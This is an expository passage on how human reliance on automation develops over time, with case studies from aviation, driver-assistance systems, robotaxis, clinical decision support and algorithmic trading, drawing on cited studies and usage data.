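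The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has treated the loss of manual flying skill as a risk. In 2013 a working group of FAA and industry experts reported that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. That year the FAA urged airlines to encourage manual flying, and in 2022 it published fuller guidance on how pilots should practise it.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

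Fighter pilots have accepted a system that can take the controls away from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014 after more than three decades of research. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

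Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely disturbs a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The manoeuvre is also simple enough for pilots to understand.

This acceptance could be fragile. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. That would be a sudden drop in reliance, although it is one pilot's prediction rather than an observed event. The prediction is plausible because the system made only 12 rescues across the fleet in about nine years. Most pilots never see it save an aircraft, so their first direct experience of it could well be a false alarm.

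### The second pilot

Airliners can already fly much of a normal flight by themselves. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls. But European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

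Manufacturers have proposed a smaller change than removing one pilot altogether. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared this with normal two-pilot flying for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, and found several jobs of the second pilot that existing technology can't do equally well:

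- **Noticing that a colleague is ill.** In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes or heart are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- **Catching mistakes.** In a simulator, a pilot who was flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The error came to light only after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together.
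- **Taking over quickly.** A pilot who has just woken up can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found it hard to follow a rule that made the woken pilot wait before helping.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the proposal is as safe as two-pilot flying, but it did not conclude that the proposal is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues couldn't assess some of the planned technology because the manufacturers hadn't supplied the details. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation can't replace the second pilot without compromising safety, though its members also have jobs at stake.

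EASA now wants proof of new cockpit technology's benefits on two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. The agency has postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

This limit also has intermediate levels. Pilots may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in their seat while a colleague flies. The manufacturers' proposal would extend the time one pilot can fly alone to between two and two and a half hours, and a later stage could leave one pilot in charge from take-off to landing. If EASA approved the proposal, the rule would change on a single date, but airlines would still have to equip aircraft and train crews, so use would probably grow over years.

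A regulator can also withdraw permission at once. In September 2026 the FAA ended an exemption that had let some owners fly older Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot for 40 years (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The exemption covered roughly 1,250 aircraft by then. The FAA cited widespread noncompliance and a higher accident rate for single-pilot flights in certain models. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the agency was open to restoring single-pilot flying, but that operators might have to complete extra training and modify their aircraft. The rules would then show a kind of hysteresis, because regaining permission would take more than keeping it did. But the rules govern crew size and don't show how much the pilots relied on automation.

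### Drivers' first month with partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to these systems. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks each. Cameras recorded what the drivers did with their hands.

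The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo's software changed twice during the study. The table gives the share of motorway driving time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
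| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer of these things with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system closely. In the second two weeks they did more. Group C was distracted about a third of the time in both periods.

The groups may have differed mainly in how quickly they gained experience. For the first two weeks, the researchers analysed about ten minutes of Pilot Assist driving per person in group A, 14 in group B and two hours in group C. If drivers are cautious only for the first half hour or so, their caution would dominate the early averages for A and B but hardly show in C's. Group C's software, which was the latest version, or its training could also explain the difference. The training emphasised the system's benefits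 for group C and its limits for A and B.

The rise in groups A and B was also measured over very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and one or two drivers eating a meal could account for much of it. Group B's odds of distraction rose by an estimated factor of 4.4, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.2 to 15.8. In group A, the overall increase could have been due to chance, though the rise in eating, grooming and similar activities was statistically significant.

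Two half-month averages can't show whether attention declined steadily or suddenly. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) has weekly records for 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to turn the steering wheel slightly from time to time. If they didn't, it displayed a reminder, then added warning sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

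| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Average length of a first reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.0 seconds |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.0 seconds |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.1 seconds |

Drivers ended reminders sooner after the first week but did not improve further. First reminders became more common mainly between the second and third weeks, then levelled off. Meanwhile, escalated warnings became rarer. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to respond before the warnings escalated. Their hands were on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but 43% in the fourth.

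Drivers' gaze changed less. Around first reminders, they spent nine percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulder in the fourth week than in the first. But they spent eight points less looking at the car's central screen, so their time looking at the road probably changed very little.

The results of both trials fit a short period of getting used to the system, followed by a plateau, better than a steady decline over the month. But they don't show how individual drivers changed. One Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall from nine lockouts in the first week to one in the fourth may largely reflect one person's learning. A month is also too short to show whether attention declines again after a year.

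Other evidence on attention is mixed. A study described by InsideEVs, a car news site, found that drivers looked away from the road more often with Autopilot than without it, but didn't find enough evidence to call such systems unsafe. Loveday's *Level 2 Systems Like Tesla Autopilot May Increase Driver Awareness* (2021) reports an IIHS study that suggested the opposite of the institute's earlier work.

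### Why time engaged can mislead

In the Volvo trial, drivers used the automation less over time, even as some paid less attention while using it. Pilot Assist's share of the analysed driving time fell from 8% to 6% in group A, from 13% to 6% in group B and from 44% to 24% in group C. Distraction during Pilot Assist use more than tripled in groups A and B and stayed high in group C. A manufacturer that recorded only time engaged would have missed this distraction and concluded that reliance was falling.

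As with Claude Code's auto-approval figures, some of this could reflect who kept using the system. Cautious drivers may have stopped after two weeks while distracted ones continued.

Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. About half of Tesla's first reminders appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Other drivers triggered the sensor with a knee. Mueller and colleagues also analysed behaviour only during alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. By the fourth week, reminders appeared about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 miles per hour, so at that speed the analysis would have covered only about an eighth of the drive.

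Gaze is closer to what researchers want to know, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Video is also hard to code consistently. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that disengagement more than doubled over a month among the drivers who later became group A. After recoding the video, the institute revised this to say that disengagement had more than tripled.

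Unmonitored reliance means following the machine without being ready to notice its errors. Seeded tests measure this more directly than the field trials on public roads did, because they record whether a person catches a known error. The field trials could only record behaviour that makes a missed error more likely. Airlines can run seeded tests safely in a simulator.

### Removing the safety driver

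Unlike a private driver, a robotaxi company must decide when to stop putting an employee in its test cars to intervene if needed. Each car either has this monitor or doesn't, so the change is abrupt for any one trip, but the whole fleet can take months to change over.

Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, followed this pattern. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the cars would begin to operate without monitors. Seven months later, there were signs that the whole Austin service was doing so, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cites the creator of a website that tracks the cars (*数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also describes the change as slow. A count of the cars without monitors would have shown a gradual change, even though a headline in January could have suggested a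 sudden one.

Tesla's mileage without monitors then rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The company added over 620,000 miles in about six weeks, after taking roughly six months to reach the first 380,000 if the count began in January. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was still about 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

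These totals can rise quickly even if Tesla is no more willing to do without monitors than before, because it was also expanding to other cities. The weekly share of trips in each city with no monitor on board would be a better measure of the company's reliance on its software. Even that would leave out remote staff, who may still watch over a car that has no monitor inside.

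## Clinical decision support: ignored alerts, abandoned tools and growing use

Clinical decision support systems advise doctors and nurses about individual patients, and clinicians are usually free to ignore them. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer systems use AI to interpret scans or comment on a whole case. Clinicians dismiss most of the rule-based warnings, while their use of AI tools has grown quickly in some places and dwindled in others.

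### Why clinicians dismiss most alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians reject or change, and it ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies.

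Such rates don't show how individual clinicians differ. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, had records for 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Near-zero reliance was typical of these clinicians. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the median clinician accepted 0.0% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and three quarters accepted no more than 0.3%.

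Clinicians often have good reason to override a warning. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug interaction warnings classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies at other hospitals in which over 90% of overrides were inappropriate.

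Frequent false alarms tempt doctors to stop reading warnings. Suppose that three warnings in 100 matter and that each takes 15 seconds to read and consider. A doctor would need 25 minutes to read all 100 and find the three problems. Dismissing them all unread would save most of that time and would be the right response to 97 of them. If the hospital later removes most of the false alarms, a doctor who no longer reads the warnings may never notice. The operators in Gao and Lee's model were slow to return to repaired automation for the same reason.

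Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for this kind of habit in the records of 1,152 physicians in Singapore. The hospital had introduced an alert about patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. The researchers calculated the strength of each physician's habit after every alert:

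new habit = old habit + α × (action − old habit)

Here the action is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for any other response, and α sets how fast the habit forms. Habit starts at 0 and, if α is 0.1, reaches 0.65 after 10 dismissals and 0.88 after 20. One response other than a dismissal then lowers it only to 0.79. An increase of one standard deviation in habit was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

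The comparison was within each physician, so the result doesn't simply reflect some physicians dismissing more alerts than others. But a physician may have repeatedly dismissed the same patient's alert for the same good reason, such as not being in charge of the catheter. The alert's design also inflated the override rate, because a dismissed alert came back whenever the physician reopened the patient's record, whereas an answered one did not. A physician who dismissed an alert ten times and then answered it would have an override rate of 91%. Physicians gave 5,813 proper responses for 1,874 patients, or about three per patient.

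### Whether alert fatigue builds up over time

People often explain high override rates by "alert fatigue", but researchers rarely measure it as a change. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall from an established baseline in appropriate responses to alerts.

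The few studies that tracked responses over time disagree. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and found no decline in acceptance after an initial peak. The number of reminders mattered more, with clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. But an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Singapore, physicians spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first catheter alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth.

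Over longer periods, the change has been slow. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, a rise of less than half a percentage point a year. Clinicians were already overriding most alerts in 2004, and such a small rise reveals little about how individual clinicians first came to ignore them.

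Clinicians don't always end up ignoring alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. The warning appeared only 2,361 times in five years, and clinicians accepted it between 60% and 66% of the time each year. They accepted 96% of warnings for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40% for patients who had such a record. Clinicians seem to have judged each case individually, perhaps reasoning that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again.

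Clinicians' responses to an alert also depend on the consequences of ignoring it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1.0%. The three alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the consequences of ignoring them may not explain the whole difference.

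### Having a tool, using it and following its advice

The headline figures on medical AI mostly measure whether hospitals have adopted it, not how often their doctors use it. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic health records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

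Surveys of physicians come closer to measuring use. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* puts the association's 2026 figure at 72%. Much of this use has little to do with advice about a patient. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that the most common uses were documenting care and summarising research. The survey figures therefore include physicians who use AI to write up their notes but make every diagnosis without it.

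Some physicians don't know whether they use AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 eye-care professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*. Only four used AI decision support for clinical work, and another four weren't sure whether their scanners already included it.

Cleveland Clinic's AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations with patients, shows how far adoption and use can differ. Over 4,000 clinicians, about 80% of those in the clinic's outpatient care, adopted it within four months. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* reports that a year after the rollout, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits. That figure leaves out those who tried it and soon gave up, and it doesn't measure how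 carefully clinicians checked the notes.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has recorded the growth of a tool that does give medical advice. AI Consult is a button in the patient's electronic record. When a clinician presses it, the system sends the details of the visit to the language model GPT-4, which comments on the diagnosis or treatment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. The monthly number of requests shows the path:

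| Month in 2024 | Requests to AI Consult |
|---|---|
| February | 1,871 |
| March | 3,568 |
| April | 3,164 |
| May | 5,156 |
| June | 8,858 |
| July | 14,939 |
| August | 17,095 |
| September | 20,085 |

Growth was modest at first, fastest between June and July, and slower afterwards. Use across Penda as a whole changed gradually over several months, but the totals don't show how individual clinicians changed. Some clinicians made several requests in one visit, so requests are only a rough guide to the number of visits.

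Seven of the staff interviewed recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the AI might replace them. Obong'o and colleagues link the later growth in use to training, support from colleagues and increasing trust. They don't say when Penda promoted the tool, so it is unclear how much use would have grown without that promotion, or whether the jump in July followed a particular campaign.

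Eighteen clinicians said they relied on AI Consult for a range of tasks, ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision, and six kept it for complex or ambiguous cases. Some skipped it when they felt sure of themselves. Obong'o and colleagues see this as a weakness of any tool that runs only when the clinician asks, since a clinician who is confident but wrong won't use it.

The records show how often clinicians asked for advice but not how often they followed it. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet in interviews they described errors, such as recommendations for drugs that weren't available in Kenya and a cough syrup that the AI mistook for an antibiotic. The ratings may therefore be a better measure of general goodwill than of whether clinicians checked each answer.

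### AI stethoscopes in Britain

British general practices moved in the opposite direction with an AI stethoscope that listens for signs of heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. Researchers gave the device to 96 of the 205 practices in the TRICORDER trial. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscope. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that after a year, these 96 practices had not diagnosed significantly more heart failure overall than the others, mainly because many doctors didn't use the device consistently.

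Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of practices with the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that nearly 40% had stopped altogether. The two figures are compatible if about 30% still used it infrequently. Both figures are for whole practices, which typically had about ten trained staff each, so they don't show whether individual doctors stopped using the device suddenly or gradually.

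Use was also very uneven. Pillay reports that five practices made 34% of all recordings. With nearly 13,000 examinations in total, those five averaged almost 900 each. The others averaged about 94, or fewer than two a week, and the device never became routine for most practices.

The main obstacle was the extra work of entering results by hand, because the device wasn't connected to clinicians' patient records. Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, an American trial in which an algorithm read heart tracings automatically and sent its recommendation through the patient's record. Uptake was nearly complete. The trials differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a few minutes of extra work can be enough to stop doctors from using an accurate tool.

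False alarms may have contributed. Two thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it, according to Digital Health. Patients examined with the device were still about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who weren't. Doctors chose whom to examine, so they may already have suspected heart failure in some of these patients, which could explain some of the difference.

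A tool can still influence doctors after they stop using it. In *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, most family doctors stopped using a program that helped them take patients off stomach-acid drugs. Technical problems and lack of time contributed, but several doctors said they had absorbed its main message and no longer needed it. A usage log would show the same decline if they had stopped because they rejected the advice.

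### How clinicians learn where an AI goes wrong

Radiologists who have used AI for years describe relying on it more for some findings than for others. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts. Several radiologists said they first read the image themselves, then checked the AI's output and looked again wherever it differed from their reading. With experience they learned its typical mistakes, such as misreading nipple shadows or heart monitor wires. They now recheck the findings it often gets wrong and move faster through those it handles well.

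This is calibrated reliance by type of finding, much like that of the doctor in the earlier example who decided separately for each kind of question. An eye doctor whom Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed described being similarly selective. The AI had several times advised against treatment because it missed a second disease or a disease in an unusual place, and the doctors overrode it.

These are people's own accounts, which nobody checked against records. The study in Thailand also required at least three years' experience with AI, which excluded radiologists who had tried it and quickly given up. Some of the AI experts had seen less balanced behaviour. One said of doctors that "if they trust, they trust completely; if they distrust, they distrust completely".

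### Agreement with AI over ten sessions

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tracked agreement with AI more directly. At each of two British hospital trusts, four readers reviewed AI findings on 180 old chest X-rays, 18 in each of ten sessions over three months. They accepted an output only if they agreed with every finding in it. For the second site, the researchers estimated:

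log-odds of accepting = 0.832 + 0.074 × session number + the reader's own tendency

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of accepting to the chance of rejecting. For a typical reader, the equation gives an acceptance rate of about 71% in the first session and 83% in the tenth. At the first site, acceptance began at about 72% and didn't rise.

The equation assumes a steady trend, so it would describe a sudden jump as a gradual climb. It also combines readers who behaved differently. At the second site, one reader agreed with the AI more and more, another agreed less and less, one stayed level and one fluctuated. None differed enough from the site's average for the researchers to rule out chance. With only 18 images per session, a reader's acceptance rate would vary by about 11 percentage points by chance alone.

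The simulation could show that a hospital can monitor such trends, but not whether the readers were right to agree with the AI. The researchers had no correct diagnoses to compare with the AI's findings and didn't sort the images by difficulty. The readers weren't treating patients in the simulation. Those at the first site were experienced radiographers with dedicated time for the reviews, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical duties. Fatigue or inexperience could explain the difference between the sites just as well as growing familiarity with the AI.

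### What happens when the AI is switched off

Relying on AI can also affect how well clinicians work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

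The researchers suggested that doctors had become less attentive when working without AI. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and critics pointed to a change in workload. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed between the periods. If AI did cause the drop, the effect lasted at least briefly after the AI was switched off, which would be a form of hysteresis. The two averages don't show how quickly performance fell.

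### Why acceptance might rise

Clinicians may accept more of a tool's advice over time because they have learned when to trust it. The average acceptance rate can also rise because people who dislike the tool stop using it, as it can with Claude Code's auto-approval figures. Suppose 50 doctors accept 80% of a tool's advice and another 50 accept 40%, for an average of 60%. If the second 50 stop using it, the average rises to 80%, even though none of the remaining doctors accepts more advice than before. Improvements to the tool can also raise acceptance, even if clinicians apply the same standards.

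Sceptics dropping out can't explain the growth at Penda, because the 47% is a share of all visits, including those of clinicians who never pressed the button. Improvements to AI Consult probably don't explain it either, since Penda's only change to the tool during the study was to add a rarely used option in September. Clinicians' growing confidence and encouragement from the organisation are more plausible explanations. But nobody recorded whether clinicians followed the advice, so the figures can't show that they became better at judging it.

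In the British X-ray study, the same readers took part throughout and the AI didn't change. If the rise at the second site was real, the readers had either become better at recognising good output or started to defer to the AI. A test with planted errors could distinguish the two. Readers who had become better at recognising good output would accept more of the correct findings and fewer of the errors, while readers who had started to defer would accept more of both.

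## Algorithmic trading: market shares and the move from floor to screen

Traders whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds decide to rely on the machine in advance, when they choose what the program will do and within what limits. They can't accept or reject each trade as a doctor can each recommendation from a clinical tool. Because exchanges record every trade, researchers can follow a whole market's move to machines over many years.

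### What traders hand over

In its most limited role, a trading program carries out an order that a person has already decided on. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) gives the example of a pension fund manager who wants 30,000 IBM shares. The manager might once have hired a broker to stand on the exchange floor and buy a few at a time to avoid driving up the price. By 2007, almost every large broker-dealer offered programs to do this. The manager still decides what to buy, and the program chooses the time, size and price of each small purchase.

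Other programs continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell, as professional market-makers used to do by hand. Still others decide what to trade, for example when the exchange rates between three currencies are briefly out of line. Someone who uses this last kind gives up much more judgement than the pension fund manager does, but market statistics usually count all of these trades as automated.

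Nobody could approve such orders individually. By the end of 2005, the average large-company stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) generated about 250 electronic messages a minute, such as new orders and cancellations. At five seconds each, a person would need about 21 minutes to approve one minute's messages.

Delegation is therefore complete for any single order, but it can still be partial overall, because a firm can use programs for only some of its trading and can cap the size, price or number of their orders. In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed pre-trade risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*). Slower programs also leave time for supervision, and *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) notes that people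 still commonly monitored many of them.

### How the automated share grew

Chaboud and colleagues studied EBS, an electronic platform on which banks trade currencies with one another. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer entered each instruction, so the researchers didn't have to guess. The platform began to allow algorithmic trading in 2003, and its use grew over the next four years rather than jumping at once. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of trading in euros against dollars and dollars against yen, and about 80% in euros against yen.

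The 60% figure overstates how dominant computers were. In the two dollar markets, computers were on both sides of only 10% to 15% of trading. If they were on exactly one side of another 45% to 50%, they did 35% to 38% of all the buying and selling.

Much of the growth also came from firms new to the platform. In an earlier version of the paper, Chaboud and colleagues report that about half of the algorithmic volume was thought to come from hedge funds and similar firms. Only banks could use EBS until 2003, and the funds could trade there only by computer until shortly before the paper appeared. If banks trade 100 million euros by hand and funds then add 25 million of algorithmic trading, the automated share rises from zero to 20%, although no bank has changed how it trades.

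US share trading has a longer but less exact record. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld cite an estimate that algorithms went from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to a third of US volume by 2007. They couldn't identify algorithmic orders directly, so they used electronic messages as a proxy. For the largest NYSE companies, there was one message for every $7,000 of trading in early 2001 and one for every $1,100 at the end of 2005. Messages rose almost without interruption, but they would also have risen if existing programs had begun to split orders into smaller pieces. High-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, has no precise legal or regulatory definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), so two estimates of it may cover different firms.

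*Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) compared two periods of two years in US futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The table shows the automated share of volume.

| Product group | November 2014 to October 2016 | November 2016 to October 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | +13.5 |
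| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | +9.0 |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | +7.0 |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | +4.4 |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | +2.1 |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | +1.7 |

The automated share rose in every group, mostly by more where it had been lower. This is consistent with gradual growth that slows near the top, although the two-year averages and smoothed daily charts could hide sudden changes. Some sudden changes are still visible in individual products. In futures on the Nasdaq 100 share index, trades between two computers gave way to trades between a computer and a person during the first half of 2017, and the new mix then held steady. This was the only product examined in which the automated share fell.

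A rising automated share can mean that people have switched to programs or that programs have added trades. In agriculture, manual trading fell from 4.2% to 3.5% of all volume across the product groups, while automated trading rose from 4.3% to 4.7%, so some traders had probably switched. In metals, manual trading stayed at 1.2% of all volume while automated trading rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, so the biggest increase in the table seems to be largely added automated trading.

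Another CFTC study from about the same time reports higher shares. According to Gizmodo, it examined eight markets and found only livestock below 70%. Haynes and Roberts, by contrast, put grains and oilseeds at 55%. The studies may have covered different dates or counted trades between a person and a computer differently. Combining an early figure from one study with a late figure from the other would show a jump that never happened.

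### New York's gradual switch

Floor traders' share of NYSE volume fell over more than 15 years, from 70% in 1990–91 to 55% in 1997, about half in 1999 and slightly more than 20% in June 2006, according to *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007). Electronic orders can come from a person at a keyboard, so these figures measure the decline of face-to-face trading and are only indirect evidence of the growth of algorithms.

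The exchange introduced two reforms in some stocks before others, which helps to separate the reforms' effects from a general trend. If trading changes only in the stocks that already have a reform, a general trend can't explain the difference.

In the first months of 2003, software took over the job of updating each stock's best available prices, which a dealer called a specialist had done by hand. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that the change increased electronic messages, since traders and their programs got quicker feedback. Automating the exchange's prices thus made other people's programs more active, but the messages don't show whether any trader started using a program for the first time. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for large companies, though not significantly for smaller ones.

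The second reform, called Hybrid, expanded automatic execution between October 2006 and January 2007. The largest order that a computer could execute without a specialist rose from 1,099 shares to one million, and automatic execution became the default for many orders. In a sample of 500 stocks, the floor's share fell from 15% in the month before a stock's switch to 11% in the month after. Across the exchange, the floor's losses had averaged about four percentage points a year since 1999, so with Hybrid the floor lost roughly a year's worth of share in two months.

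Floor trading was also declining before and after the reform, so Hybrid temporarily sped up an existing decline. Most of the stocks switched within a few weeks of one another, so Hendershott and Moulton also compared them with similar stocks on Nasdaq, a rival exchange. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), reports that the time to execute an order fell from 10 seconds to less than one, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

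Hybrid's design may have softened the change. Specialists and floor brokers could now place orders electronically, and people still ran the opening and closing auctions. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), based on a study of the NYSE between 2003 and 2012, uses its title term for automation that preserves a market's social structure.

### How London lost the Bund

The market for Bund futures did tip from floor to screen. These futures, on ten-year German government bonds, were among the most heavily traded financial instruments in the world in the 1990s. Traders at the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) bought and sold them by shouting in a pit. From 1990, a German exchange that later became part of Eurex offered a competing contract on screens.

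Eurex had 24% of the trading by 1993 and about 35% at the start of 1997. LIFFE's share then fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997 and 8 points a month between January and July 1998 (Pirrong, 2005, *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*). The table's figures for March and April come from Verity (1998), *Liffe still losing ground to rival*, and the rest come from Pirrong.

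| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | About 65% |
| March 1998 | About 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| July 1998 | Less than 5% |
| October 1998 | Less than 0.1% |

When the June contract expired, LIFFE's traders held a minute's silence, The Independent reported.

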